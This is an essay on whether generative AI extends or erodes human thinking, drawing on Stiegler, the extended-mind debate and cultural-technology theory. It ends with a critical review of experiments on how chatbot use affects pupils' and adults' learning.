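Tournesol doesn't generate text, so it is an alternative to YouTube's recommendations rather than to ChatGPT. But it resembles the training of a chatbot more than Alombert acknowledges, because in both cases people's judgements of content guide the software. Tournesol's criteria are public and anyone can take part, whereas a company that trains a chatbot chooses both the judges and the criteria. When Verdier and Lemoine praised Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for trying to align its models with ethical principles,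 Alombert answered that people would first have to agree on what those principles should be.

### Three ways to prepare a literature review

The three questions about contributing, taking knowledge back in and interpreting are easier to apply to a particular task. Suppose Nadia, a doctoral student, has to review forty studies of whether learning to read and write improves reasoning.

She could work with pen and paper, filling in a card for each study. Around the twelfth card she notices that nearly everyone in these studies who could read had also been to school, which is the problem Scribner and Cole went to Liberia to get around. She goes back and adds a line to each earlier card. Two months later she knows the studies well and has decided for herself what they are evidence for. But nobody else can add to her cards, and she has missed a study her library does not hold.

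Nadia could instead join five colleagues who share their links and notes online, labelling each link as Stiegler recommended. One of them has linked the research on Wolof children to the research on the Vai, with the label "disputes" and a note that only the Vai research separates literacy from schooling. Another has replied that the tests looked like schoolwork anyway. Nadia can answer them both, and later readers will see the whole argument. She contributes more than she did with the cards, but she may not take much in, because the software lets her repeat the point about schooling without having read either study.

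Or she could ask a language model for a 3,000-word review with references and have it within minutes. Every summary in it might be accurate, but if it groups the studies by continent and concludes that the evidence is mixed, the problem with schooling will be hard to see, because nearly every group contains the same flaw. On another day the model might have organized the review around schooling, a well-known issue in this field, and the result might have been better than what Nadia would have written. Even then, she could not explain to an examiner why schooling matters so much. Either way, she would have been given an answer to the most important question, what these studies are evidence for, before she knew it had to be asked.

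Some people expect checking to become the main human job. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) uses Stiegler's idea of grammatization to describe office work in which programs write the text and people check it and take responsibility for it. Nadia can check that each reference exists and that each summary matches its study. It is harder for her to judge whether "by continent" is a good way to divide the studies, because she has to think of a better one, and she would probably have thought of it while reading the studies herself.

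The order in which she works therefore makes a large difference. If she first reads a dozen of the studies and writes an outline, she can then ask the same program for studies that do not fit it, including some in languages she cannot read. She would still be interpreting the studies and would learn from the program's suggestions. Alombert similarly says that people should learn to write with a pencil, master syntax and construct arguments before they write prompts, just as they should learn to multiply on paper before they use a calculator. Verdier adds that French navy officers begin their training on a sailing ship. Learning the skill first is a reasonable answer to the problem of how much people must take back in, though it applies more to beginners than to skilled writers who stop writing.

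Alombert contrasts chatbots with a research tool that she developed with colleagues and a programmer. The tool turns the speech in online videos into text, so that a researcher can search for a word and jump to the moment when somebody says it. This saves hours of watching, but the researcher still has to decide what to look for and what to make of it. A chatbot, in her example, gives her a ready-made answer without its sources. But the contrast is as much between two requests as between two technologies, since a researcher could also ask a chatbot to find passages to read. Longo, though at least as hostile as Alombert to the claims that companies make for AI, thinks that language models could serve as a search engine immensely more powerful than Google's.

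### The tool, its users and its owners

Lemoine said that the effect of a *pharmakon* depends on the dose, and asked Alombert why she treats AI as a poison from the start. She answered that algorithms in general can be remedy or poison, but that generative AI, as the big technology companies now deploy it, rests on an industrial and economic model that is toxic in itself. In her 2025 essay she had already written that the harm comes less from digital writing than from the near-monopolies that control it. By 2026 she no longer looked for a better version of today's conversational AI and instead wanted different technologies, such as small specialized models that run locally and automate only tasks that people have jointly decided to automate.

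She also denies that everything depends on how people use the tool. Companies design chatbots to produce complete answers and to keep people coming back, and a user who wants something else has to work against that design. Her view is close to Stiegler's view of television. Nadia's case partly supports it, because the program doesn't require her to write an outline first, and asking for 3,000 words is easiest.

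But ownership supports less of the argument than Alombert wants it to. If a public university ran a free chatbot for its students, without advertising or data collection, few of her objections to the companies would apply. Nadia could still ask it for her literature review, and she would learn just as little. The argument about memory and imagination does not depend on profit. If it is sound, it applies to any program that supplies finished text on request, whoever owns it, when someone uses it in place of writing she needed to do herself.

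Ownership does affect how the program is likely to behave. The university could have its chatbot ask for an outline before drafting anything, and put up with the complaints. A company that needs subscribers has less reason to annoy them. Alombert makes a related point about chatbots as companions. She thinks people change by coping with others who disagree, misunderstand and lose patience. Users don't have to cope with any of this when a chatbot is always available and mostly agrees with them. Nadia's supervisor might tell her that dividing the studies by continent is silly, whereas a chatbot will probably say so only if she asks for criticism. Alombert would like to stop chatbots from saying "I", because the word encourages people to treat a commercial service as a person.

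With the economist Gaël Giraud, she has also proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund to support good content and platforms like Wikipedia. The fund would compensate people whose writing the companies used, but it would do much less about the harm that worries Nony, because machines would still collect data that the people it describes never see. Longo, by contrast, mainly attacks the belief that nobody will need to study because machines will know everything. He thinks this belief helps employers to lower wages and politicians to present ignorance as a virtue. He does not object to machines that assist workers, and expects them to raise both skills and pay.

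Alombert's own examples include a language model that helps people express themselves. The artist Judith Deschamps works with old people, some of them ill, who have difficulty telling the story of their lives. Alombert reports that the model was trained on conversations between Deschamps and the participants and can help them write. The participants supply the memories, and Deschamps listens. Software of the same general kind as ChatGPT takes over part of their expression, but some of them might have expressed much less without it.

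## The case for classing language models as extensions of thinking

The people Judith Deschamps works with resemble Otto, an invented character whom philosophers have argued about since 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes anything useful he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. Inga has a good memory. Both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, and they both go there.

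Andy Clark and David Chalmers made up the story for their article "The Extended Mind". As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains, they concluded that Otto, like Inga, believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens his notebook. Inga was not thinking about the address beforehand either. She believed it because she had the information stored where she could reach it and act on it, and so did Otto. Clark and Chalmers's general rule, the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does work that people would call thinking in a brain. If a language model does for its user what the notebook does for Otto, it extends the user's mind.

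### Otto's notebook and a chatbot

Clark and Chalmers listed what set Otto's notebook apart, because they did not want to imply that people believe everything in the nearest library. Otto nearly always has the notebook with him, he can easily find what he needs, and he accepts what he reads there without checking. They added, less firmly, that he had accepted the information when he wrote it down.

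A chatbot on a phone is available nearly all the time, and it is easier to use than Otto's notebook because people can ask for what they want in their own words. However, the company that runs the chatbot can change it overnight, which does not happen to the notebook.

The trust condition is harder to apply. Taken literally, it would make a chatbot part of a user's mind only if the user believed every answer at once, without checking. But people do not trust their own memories blindly either. Someone who knows she is bad at names will check a name before introducing a guest, and her memory is still part of her mind.

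Clark made a similar argument in 2025, applying the idea to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a comment in *Nature Communications*. He argued that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems from brains and outside resources, and that this should change how they see both the threats and the promise of AI. His main caveat is that users have to learn which answers to rely on, and when.

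A chatbot does worst on the condition that the user has consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is also the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, whereas much of what a chatbot produces is new to its user, so she is learning it rather than remembering it. In this respect a chatbot is closer to a well-read friend, and few people would claim that they already believe everything a friend could tell them.

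Some later philosophers relaxed the conditions by replacing the checklist with degrees of reliability, trust and fit to the individual user, as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) describe in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*. *From computers to cultivation* also pairs parity with a "complementarity principle", under which a resource can be part of thinking because it does something the brain does badly, as pencil and paper do in long multiplication. A chatbot qualifies much more easily under these looser criteria.

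### Whether Inga needs a notebook

Otto could not have remembered the address, so the notebook costs him nothing. Most people who use chatbots are more like Inga. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that she starts consulting a notebook too, although she could have relied on her memory. They see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's. They take the same view of people who do a sum like 777 × 999 on paper when they could have done it in their heads. (The quick way is to take 777 from 777,000, which leaves 776,223.)

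On the extended mind view, a tool can extend someone's thinking whether or not she could manage without it, but Stiegler cared most about whether she could. Suppose Inga relies on a notebook for ten years and can no longer remember any address. A defender of the extended mind can say that her beliefs have moved from her brain to the paper and that she knows as much as ever, while Stiegler would say that she has lost knowledge.

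Someone who stores addresses in a notebook seems to know them, provided she keeps the notebook. It is harder to say the same of explanations. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) recalls spending hours asking AI systems about unfamiliar fields while working on a thesis, feeling well informed, and then hardly being able to explain or use any of it alone. A defender of the extended mind could reply that Adhikari did know these things with the chatbot to hand. But Otto, who relies on a notebook in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, can act on "53rd Street" because he still understands everything in the notebook, whereas someone who calls up an explanation she cannot follow does not know when it applies.

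Stiegler also differed from Clark over what a mind is before it has any tools. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that even when thinking spreads into the surroundings, the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". Stiegler recognized no such core. Otto can use a notebook only because he learned to read and write, and on Stiegler's account that learning had already changed how he thought. Clark's approach suits a fifty-year-old lawyer who has just started using a chatbot, since the question is whether the chatbot has joined a mind that already exists. Her ten-year-old son is a better fit for Stiegler's approach, which concerns the kind of mind that forms around the tool. The two approaches differ partly in emphasis, because *From computers to cultivation* presents the extended-mind hypothesis itself as the claim that writing and other artefacts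 are central to producing the modern human mind.

Clark's remark about the most active element raises a difficulty about AI agents. Smart and colleagues encountered a version of it when they built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. One program searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Smart and colleagues asked whether the publications extend the model as the notebook extends Otto. Smart, the lead author, doubts it, because Otto decides to open the notebook, while the model only receives what another program has found. Not all of his co-authors think this matters.

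If it does matter, a woman who asks a chatbot a question passes the test, since she starts the search and acts on the result. But if she gives an agent a goal in the morning and reads its report in the evening, the agent may have run hundreds of searches and made all the choices that followed from them. She started the work but was not the most active element in it.

### Language models as a cultural technology

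Clark and Chalmers wrote about one person with a notebook. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models with things that whole societies use to pool what their members know. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, they argue that these models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to treat them as developing minds.

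Shalizi (2025), a statistician, explains that an idea can pass from one mind to another only through something outside them, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A technology is cultural if it changes how ideas pass between minds.

Markets belong on the list because prices also carry knowledge between strangers. After a drought, a baker who has heard nothing about the harvest sees that flour costs more and bakes fewer loaves. She can act on the price even though it leaves out nearly everything about the drought. Farrell and colleagues describe a language model as a similar summary of an enormous amount of text, which people can also rework, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine.

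This would place language models among the tools people use to make sense of things together. That alone does not make them extensions of thinking, because television is also a cultural technology, and Stiegler thought it left most people with nothing to do but watch. Farrell and colleagues treat the effects of language models as a separate question and expect both good and bad ones. They accept that models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones, which could make culture more uniform, but they suggest that models with different perspectives could preserve some variety by debating one another.

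Language models differ from markets in that a chatbot's user does not affect the next person's answers. If the baker buys less flour, she lowers its price very slightly for everyone else. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, point out that companies update the leading models only at long intervals because training them is so expensive. They also argue that a model connects its users with the people who wrote its training text, while giving users the illusion that they are dealing only with a machine. A researcher with the right access to the model and the text can trace some of its output back to individual authors.

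Those authors did contribute, but much as farmers contributed to the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, a story Farrell and Shalizi retell. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners, who bought and stored the farmers' grain, could then mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it at a higher grade. The farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organize against a system that looked purely technical. They had grown all the grain but had little control over the grading, and writers are in a similar position with language models.

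However, people can contribute outside the chatbot. A user can publish what she has written with its help, and others can respond. Farrell and Shalizi also expect power to become less concentrated if small, cheap models can do much of what large ones do.

The claim that language models are not agents has become harder to defend. Farrell and colleagues wrote that a language model is no more an intelligent agent than a library card catalogue is. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, similarly call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", partly because it does not generate its own goals. Companies have since built agents on such models that write and run software for hours. The comparison with older social technologies still holds, because bureaucracies also act. A tax office can refuse a claim without being a person, though it is a less comforting comparison than a library.

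### Gunkel and the missing author

Many critics say that a language model strings words together without knowing what they stand for. Gunkel, in *Does Writing have a Future?*, replies that this complaint relies on a ranking he finds in Aristotle, in which things come first, then thoughts about them, then speech, which expresses the thoughts, and finally writing, which copies the speech. He finds the same assumptions in the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that written words only seem intelligent. He calls this way of thinking logocentrism, the term Derrida used when he attacked it. Anyone who accepts the ranking will find a language model alarming, because it writes without a voice to copy. Gunkel concludes that the ranking has always been wrong about writing.

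Gunkel draws on Roland Barthes, the French critic who proclaimed the "death of the author". Barthes held that readers give a text its meaning, so a text can be meaningful even if nobody meant anything by it. Gunkel adds that a dictionary also explains words only with other words. This comparison supports his case less than he thinks, because someone who knew no Chinese could look up words in a Chinese dictionary forever without finding out which one means "hot". Readers may supply the meaning, as Barthes said, but they need some experience outside the text to do it.

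Gunkel cites Stiegler to support the idea that all writing has an authority that does not come from its author. The two agree that writing was never just a copy of finished thoughts. But a follower of Stiegler could answer that Gunkel, in defending the text, overlooks the person who no longer writes. If readers make the meaning, they have to read well, and Stiegler thought that people learn to do so partly by learning to write. A society that stopped writing its own texts might have too few of the active readers Gunkel relies on.

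Gunkel's argument is a bigger problem for Alombert's, because she treats writing as an instrument of expression, which is one of the three habits he calls logocentric. She could give up that theory of writing and keep her practical point, because composing a letter exercises the writer's memory and imagination whether or not the writer's intentions determine what it means.

The reader's freedom to interpret a text also doesn't settle who must answer for it. Gunkel follows the philosopher Michel Foucault in calling the author a literary and legal invention. The invention is useful because it gives people someone to hold responsible for a text, such as a bank's letter refusing them a loan.

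### An abacus and a calculator

David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, sorts tools by what their users can do without them. He calls an abacus complementary because experienced users can calculate without it by picturing the beads. A pocket calculator is competitive in his terms, because using one doesn't improve people's own arithmetic and may make it worse.

To add 38 to 47 on an abacus, a user first adds three tens, which makes 77. The units column has no room for 8 more, so she adds another ten and takes away 2, which makes 85. With enough practice she can make the same moves in her head. A calculator displays 85 without showing her any moves to practise.

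Krakauer's distinction is close to Stiegler's demand for interiorization, and it is easier to test. But the result of the test depends on how someone uses the tool as well as on the tool itself. A pupil who estimates every answer before using a calculator may get better at arithmetic. A tool can also be competitive without being harmful, as calculators are for square roots, which hardly anyone now works out on paper.

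The test would class a chatbot as a tool that extends thinking if a woman learning French studies the letter it corrected for her, and as one that replaces thinking if she just posts the letter.

### A word supplied in mid-sentence

Taking the tool away works as a test only if people can distinguish what the tool did from what the user did. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a case in which this is difficult. Someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is very inspiring, but she can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she gratefully uses it to finish stating her own opinion.

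Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo expect programs to make more and more of these suggestions. They call the result "midtended" cognition because it falls between what a person intends from within and what a tool extends from outside. They define it as occurring when the program's contributions become part of how a person intentionally creates a text or picture, and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

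They think that accounts based on Otto miss such cases because a notebook contributes nothing until someone opens it. They argue that even theories that give materials a more active part do not go far enough. A potter discovers the shape of a pot partly through how the clay responds to her hands, but generative AI is like clay that shapes itself by anticipating her movements.

Most use of chatbots does not qualify as midtended cognition. When someone asks for a paragraph and gets one, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class the exchange as conversation, like working with a co-author who sends over a whole section. Midtended cognition happens on a smaller scale, word by word or note by note, as when an editing program completes a line of code while the programmer is typing it. It also becomes more intimate as the program draws on more material, from the last word typed to everything the user has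 ever written and read. AI agents have moved away from midtended cognition, since they hand over larger pieces of finished work.

A sense of authorship is weak evidence that the work is one's own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo themselves list several reasons a writer may accept a suggestion: it is the word she was about to use, she is lazy, or she is afraid that the program's standards are higher than hers. She could feel like the author in each case. When they gave ChatGPT the unfinished sentence about Deleuze, it continued with "dense and abstract for some readers." A writer who was reaching for "abstruse" might have accepted this without noticing that she had meant something slightly different and less polite.

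### Three ways of using the same program

In 2024 two French researchers, Christophe Jeunesse and Olivier Las Vergnas, borrowed two medical terms to describe how people use generative AI. A prosthesis replaces a missing limb, while an orthosis, such as a knee brace, supports an existing one. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) applies their distinction to writing. When people use a program as a prosthesis, it does the work and they exercise little critical control over it. A program used as an orthosis helps with the work, but the user still sets the aims and makes the final checks. Jeunesse and Las Vergnas also added a third term, auxesis, Greek for growth, for uses that let people produce more than they could alone, and sometimes more than they can assess.

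These names describe ways of using a program, so the same chatbot can fall under all of them. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers. One has a language model construct an argument and accepts it without examining it. The other develops the same argument in a long exchange with the model and examines it critically. Both then ask the model to write the argument up and receive exactly the same words. Software for detecting AI-written text could not tell the two researchers apart, however accurate it was, and neither could a teacher who saw only the text.

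Las Vergnas recommends keeping records of how people worked, such as earlier drafts and the reasons for their decisions. He admits that such records are always incomplete and that a long conversation with a chatbot does not prove the user was in control of it.

Auxesis is the most useful addition because the contrast between extending and replacing leaves it out. When Nadia, the doctoral student with forty studies to review, asks for summaries of research in languages she cannot read, she still decides what to look for and how to interpret it. The summaries let her review cover more research, but she cannot check them against the originals, so she is no better able to judge her sources.

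A list of uses can also suggest that people simply choose among them. Ouardi (2026), in *Habiter le tiers sociotechnique*, argues that a language model is not a neutral instrument under its user's full control, because it affects how people form their questions and work out their reasoning. She worries less about its mistakes than about losing the detours and dead ends that people learn from. Someone who gets their question from a chatbot may set the aims and check the results, as orthosis requires, and still have started from an idea of the problem that wasn't their own.

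The positions would accept quite different things as evidence:

| Position | What counts as extending thinking | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers | The user has the resource to hand, uses it easily and trusts it | She seldom has it or cannot rely on it |
| Stiegler | She takes back in what she delegates | The knowledge stays in the machine |
| Farrell and colleagues | People gain access to what others have learned and can rework it | The system forms and revises its own goals and its own picture of the world |
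| Krakauer | She does better even after losing the tool | She does no better, or worse, without it |
| Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo | Its suggestions become part of her own intentional work | She loses any sense of being the author |
| Las Vergnas | She sets the aims and checks the results | She accepts the results with little critical control |

Farrell and colleagues' account fits the table least well because it is about what kind of thing a language model is, not whether it improves anyone's thinking.

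### Earlier alarms

People who are relaxed about chatbots often point out that others have raised the same alarm before. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give the usual examples: writing, the printing press, the telephone and the internet. They argue that because people and institutions adapted each time, we should start out more sceptical of a new prediction of mental decline, but they do not think this proves it wrong.

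The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that gives a rough estimate of the chance that the fifth alarm is right. If someone begins with no idea how often a thing happens, and it then happens s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all four alarms on the list were false, the chance that the fifth is right is therefore one in six. That is much lower than the one half the rule gives before any trials, but few people would ignore a one-in-six chance of a serious decline in people's ability to reason. The rule also assumes that the five cases are alike and that somebody has counted the false alarms correctly.

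Earlier warnings about writing and print are doubtful examples of false alarms. King Thamus was right that people who can write practise their memory less. Most people think writing was worth this loss, but that does not make his prediction false. Farrell and colleagues go further and call earlier worries about misinformation, uniformity and the concentration of power justified. They point out that people responded by building institutions, including editors, peer review and libel laws for print, which took long and deliberate effort. If these institutions prevented harm, that does not show the warnings were false.

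Kallel and El Louadi also note that earlier tools mostly stored or passed on the results of people's reasoning, whereas AI agents can take over the inference itself, so the present case might differ from the others. Agents are not quite the first technology to offer this, though Kallel and El Louadi describe them that way. A calculator gets 85 from 47 and 38, and tax software works out what someone owes from her income and the rules. But each makes one narrow kind of inference, and its user still has to decide which sum to do or which facts to enter. Someone who tells an agent to sort out her taxes can hand over many of those decisions too, and she can do the same in almost any other subject without learning a new tool.

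This makes the calculator a poor guide to what schools should expect from language models. Kallel and El Louadi say that the calculator raised what people demand of mathematicians rather than destroying them. Teachers could respond to it by setting problems in which the hard part was choosing the calculation. A pupil with a language model can delegate that choice too, so her teacher has to find work that the model cannot do, or persuade her to do some work herself even though the model can do it.

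## What studies have found about users and shared sources of knowledge

Stiegler and Alombert's warnings contain two predictions that researchers have started to test. The first is that people who delegate a task to a machine will lose the ability to do it, or never acquire it. The second is that sources people maintain together, such as Wikipedia, will decay once a program answers their questions in private.

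Researchers have to take the tool away to test the prediction about users, as Krakauer's comparison of the abacus and the calculator suggests. A pupil's marks while she uses a chatbot measure how well the two do together. Her marks an hour later, without it, show what she took in, and only her marks months later show whether it lasted. Researchers have not always kept these measures apart. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticizes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) for this. The meta-analysis was meant to measure learning in 69 studies, but it reported an improvement in academic performance of 0.7 standard deviations, which would take an average student past about three quarters of her classmates.

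### Marks with the chatbot and without it

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, and PNAS published their results in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part, and each class had four ninety-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

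The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window running the language model GPT-4, which usually gave pupils a solution if they asked for one. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

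During practice, pupils with only books got 28 per cent of the marks, those with GPT Base 42 per cent and those with GPT Tutor nearly 65 per cent. In the exam, which all the pupils took without help, those who had used GPT Base got 27 per cent, while the other two groups got 32 per cent. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils with only books, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

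GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might have taught pupils the wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues tested this by matching each exam problem to the similar practice problem. If pupils had learned the program's faulty reasoning, they would have done worst on the exam problems where its reasoning had been worst in practice, but they did not. The researchers concluded that most pupils had copied the answers. Pupils who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had.

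Pupils who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as pupils with a textbook but no better in the exam, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds. The experiment also varied both the hints and the correct answers at once, though the analysis of errors suggests that the hints mattered more.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a loss of the same size in American adults after about a quarter of an hour. In their second experiment, they analysed results from 585 people who worked through problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solution already loaded. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the others.

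Most of the people with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, and those who had ignored it solved 89 per cent. The groups had started out about equally good at fractions. However, people chose for themselves how to use GPT-5, and those who ignored it may have been unusually determined.

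Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to multiply fractions. Participants who asked the AI for answers had missed practice on up to eleven problems. Some had evidently lost patience too, since they skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, against 7 per cent for people who had never had the AI. They were also paid the same whether or not they answered correctly. The experiment shows the immediate harm from what psychologists call cognitive offloading, using an outside aid to reduce mental work. It was too short to test Stiegler's claim, which is about the permanent loss of knowledge.

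Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested conditions closer to a real workplace. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. Those who had access to it during the tasks scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill they would also need to check an AI's work. The programmers without help had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably explains the wider gap.

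Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to work out how each person had used the assistant. Four who pasted in its code and asked nothing else finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are far too small to rank the methods. But the two who asked questions afterwards handed in much the same kind of work as the four who did not, as in Las Vergnas's imagined case of two researchers with identical texts.

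Testing people without AI is also getting harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and watch participants' screens.

### Fifty-four essay writers

Alombert's argument is about writing, and the study people cite most often to support it is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain waves of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same condition. Eighteen came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

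Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that the brains of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were less engaged. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of the 18 who had written unaided. When the ChatGPT users later wrote alone, their brain activity did not fully match that of people used to writing without help. Kosmyna called this "cognitive debt".

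Any tool that saves effort would be expected to lower brain activity during the task, so low activity by itself shows only offloading. The claim about debt depends on the fourth session, which had about nine people in each group. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) objects that this is too few for the number of comparisons the researchers made, and that they report one result about quotations in opposite directions in two places. The people who had written unaided had also practised doing so three times already, so the ChatGPT users may have been out of practice rather than harmed. Failing to remember one's own essay is better evidence for Alombert, because it suggests that the words never entered the writer's memory.

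Other work in this field needs even more caution. One example is the paper covered in Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Sandra Grinschgl, one of the paper's critics, wrote on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, that its results "appear to be mathematically impossible".

### Programs that teach

In several experiments, AI improved what students could do without it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these, with 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The research team included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had run the Turkish experiment. The team helped each instructor design their own AI program. Some instructors built tutors that answered a question with another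 question. Others had students interview simulated clients or gave them unlimited practice for the exam.

The team randomly chose which classes would start using AI immediately and which would wait a term, then compared their exam results with those of earlier years. Nearly all the exams were supervised and taken on paper. Scores in the classes with AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 63rd percentile. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

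The trial tested the instructors' effort along with the software. An instructor who spends weeks thinking about where her students get stuck might improve their results with new worksheets instead of software. Most of the instructors also made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the program gave an answer, but Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which designs worked. Sungu has since studied what happens when teachers put in less effort, in an experiment with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey, according to FutureEd, a research centre on education policy. The draft paper is titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", and Sungu suspects that teachers were generating homework and lesson plans with very little work of their own.

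Physics students at Harvard did even better with a carefully built AI tutor, learning more than twice as much with it in their rooms as in the usual class, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. The two groups switched methods the following week, so differences between them cannot explain the result, but all the students were at Harvard and were tested straight after the lesson. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while they studied scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it, and they were still ahead by a smaller margin a week later.

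An AI tutor may also be as good as a human one. *StudentBench* (2026) compared the two in preparing students for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, and found equivalent gains, defined as gains that differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. That margin is wider than the loss in the Turkish experiment, so a difference that mattered to students could have gone unnoticed.

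Pooling these results does not settle much. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies of people learning to program and finds an average gain of 0.14, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47. This average is of little use because it mixes programs that give answers with programs that withhold them.

The experiments with tutors show that people don't always learn less when a language model helps them. This is compatible with Stiegler's belief that the same technique can be remedy or poison, but gives it little support, because that belief allows for either result. The experiments give more support to his demand that people take back in what they delegate, because it predicts which programs will help. GPT Base let pupils leave the reasoning to the machine, while the tutors made them do some of it themselves.

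But a tutor that withholds the answer works only if the pupil can't use another chatbot. In Turkey, a teacher and a staff member were in the classroom to make sure nobody opened another website.

### Months of ordinary use

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analysed unsupervised homework by pupils in a county in central China. The researchers had up to three school years of marks for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12. In June 2025 the local education authority asked the pupils when they had started using generative AI, and about 80 per cent had. The researchers then compared how each pupil's marks changed after the pupil started using AI with the marks of pupils who had never used it.

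Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18 per cent and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20 per cent. The full loss in the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years' work, took two years to appear. About four fifths of the users handed in good homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI, which suggests that a chatbot had done it. Users who spent as long on their homework as everyone else saw only a small drop in their exam marks.

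Strömberg and colleagues did not assign AI at random, and they relied on pupils to remember when they had started using it. Losing interest in school, for example, could lead a pupil both to start using a chatbot and to do worse in exams. However, the marks of users and non-users had moved together until the date when users said they started, and only five pupils without AI ever had such a large drop.

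The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A drop of 20 per cent was 1.4 standard deviations in this county, which would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. The researchers call the drop similar to the Turkish result. It is similar as a share of the average mark, but about seven times as large in standard deviations. They explain that averaging over many subjects makes pupils' marks look more alike than they are in any one subject, but correcting for this only halves the figure. The effect also seems to be shrinking, from about 25 per cent for those who used AI in early 2023 to 16 per cent by mid-2025.

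American evidence points the same way. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, a website where students practise maths, and found that students now spend less time on problems and learn less from them. According to FutureEd, the change appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot, and it disappeared when students were supervised. The researchers could not see who was using AI, but it is difficult to think of another cause that supervision would remove.

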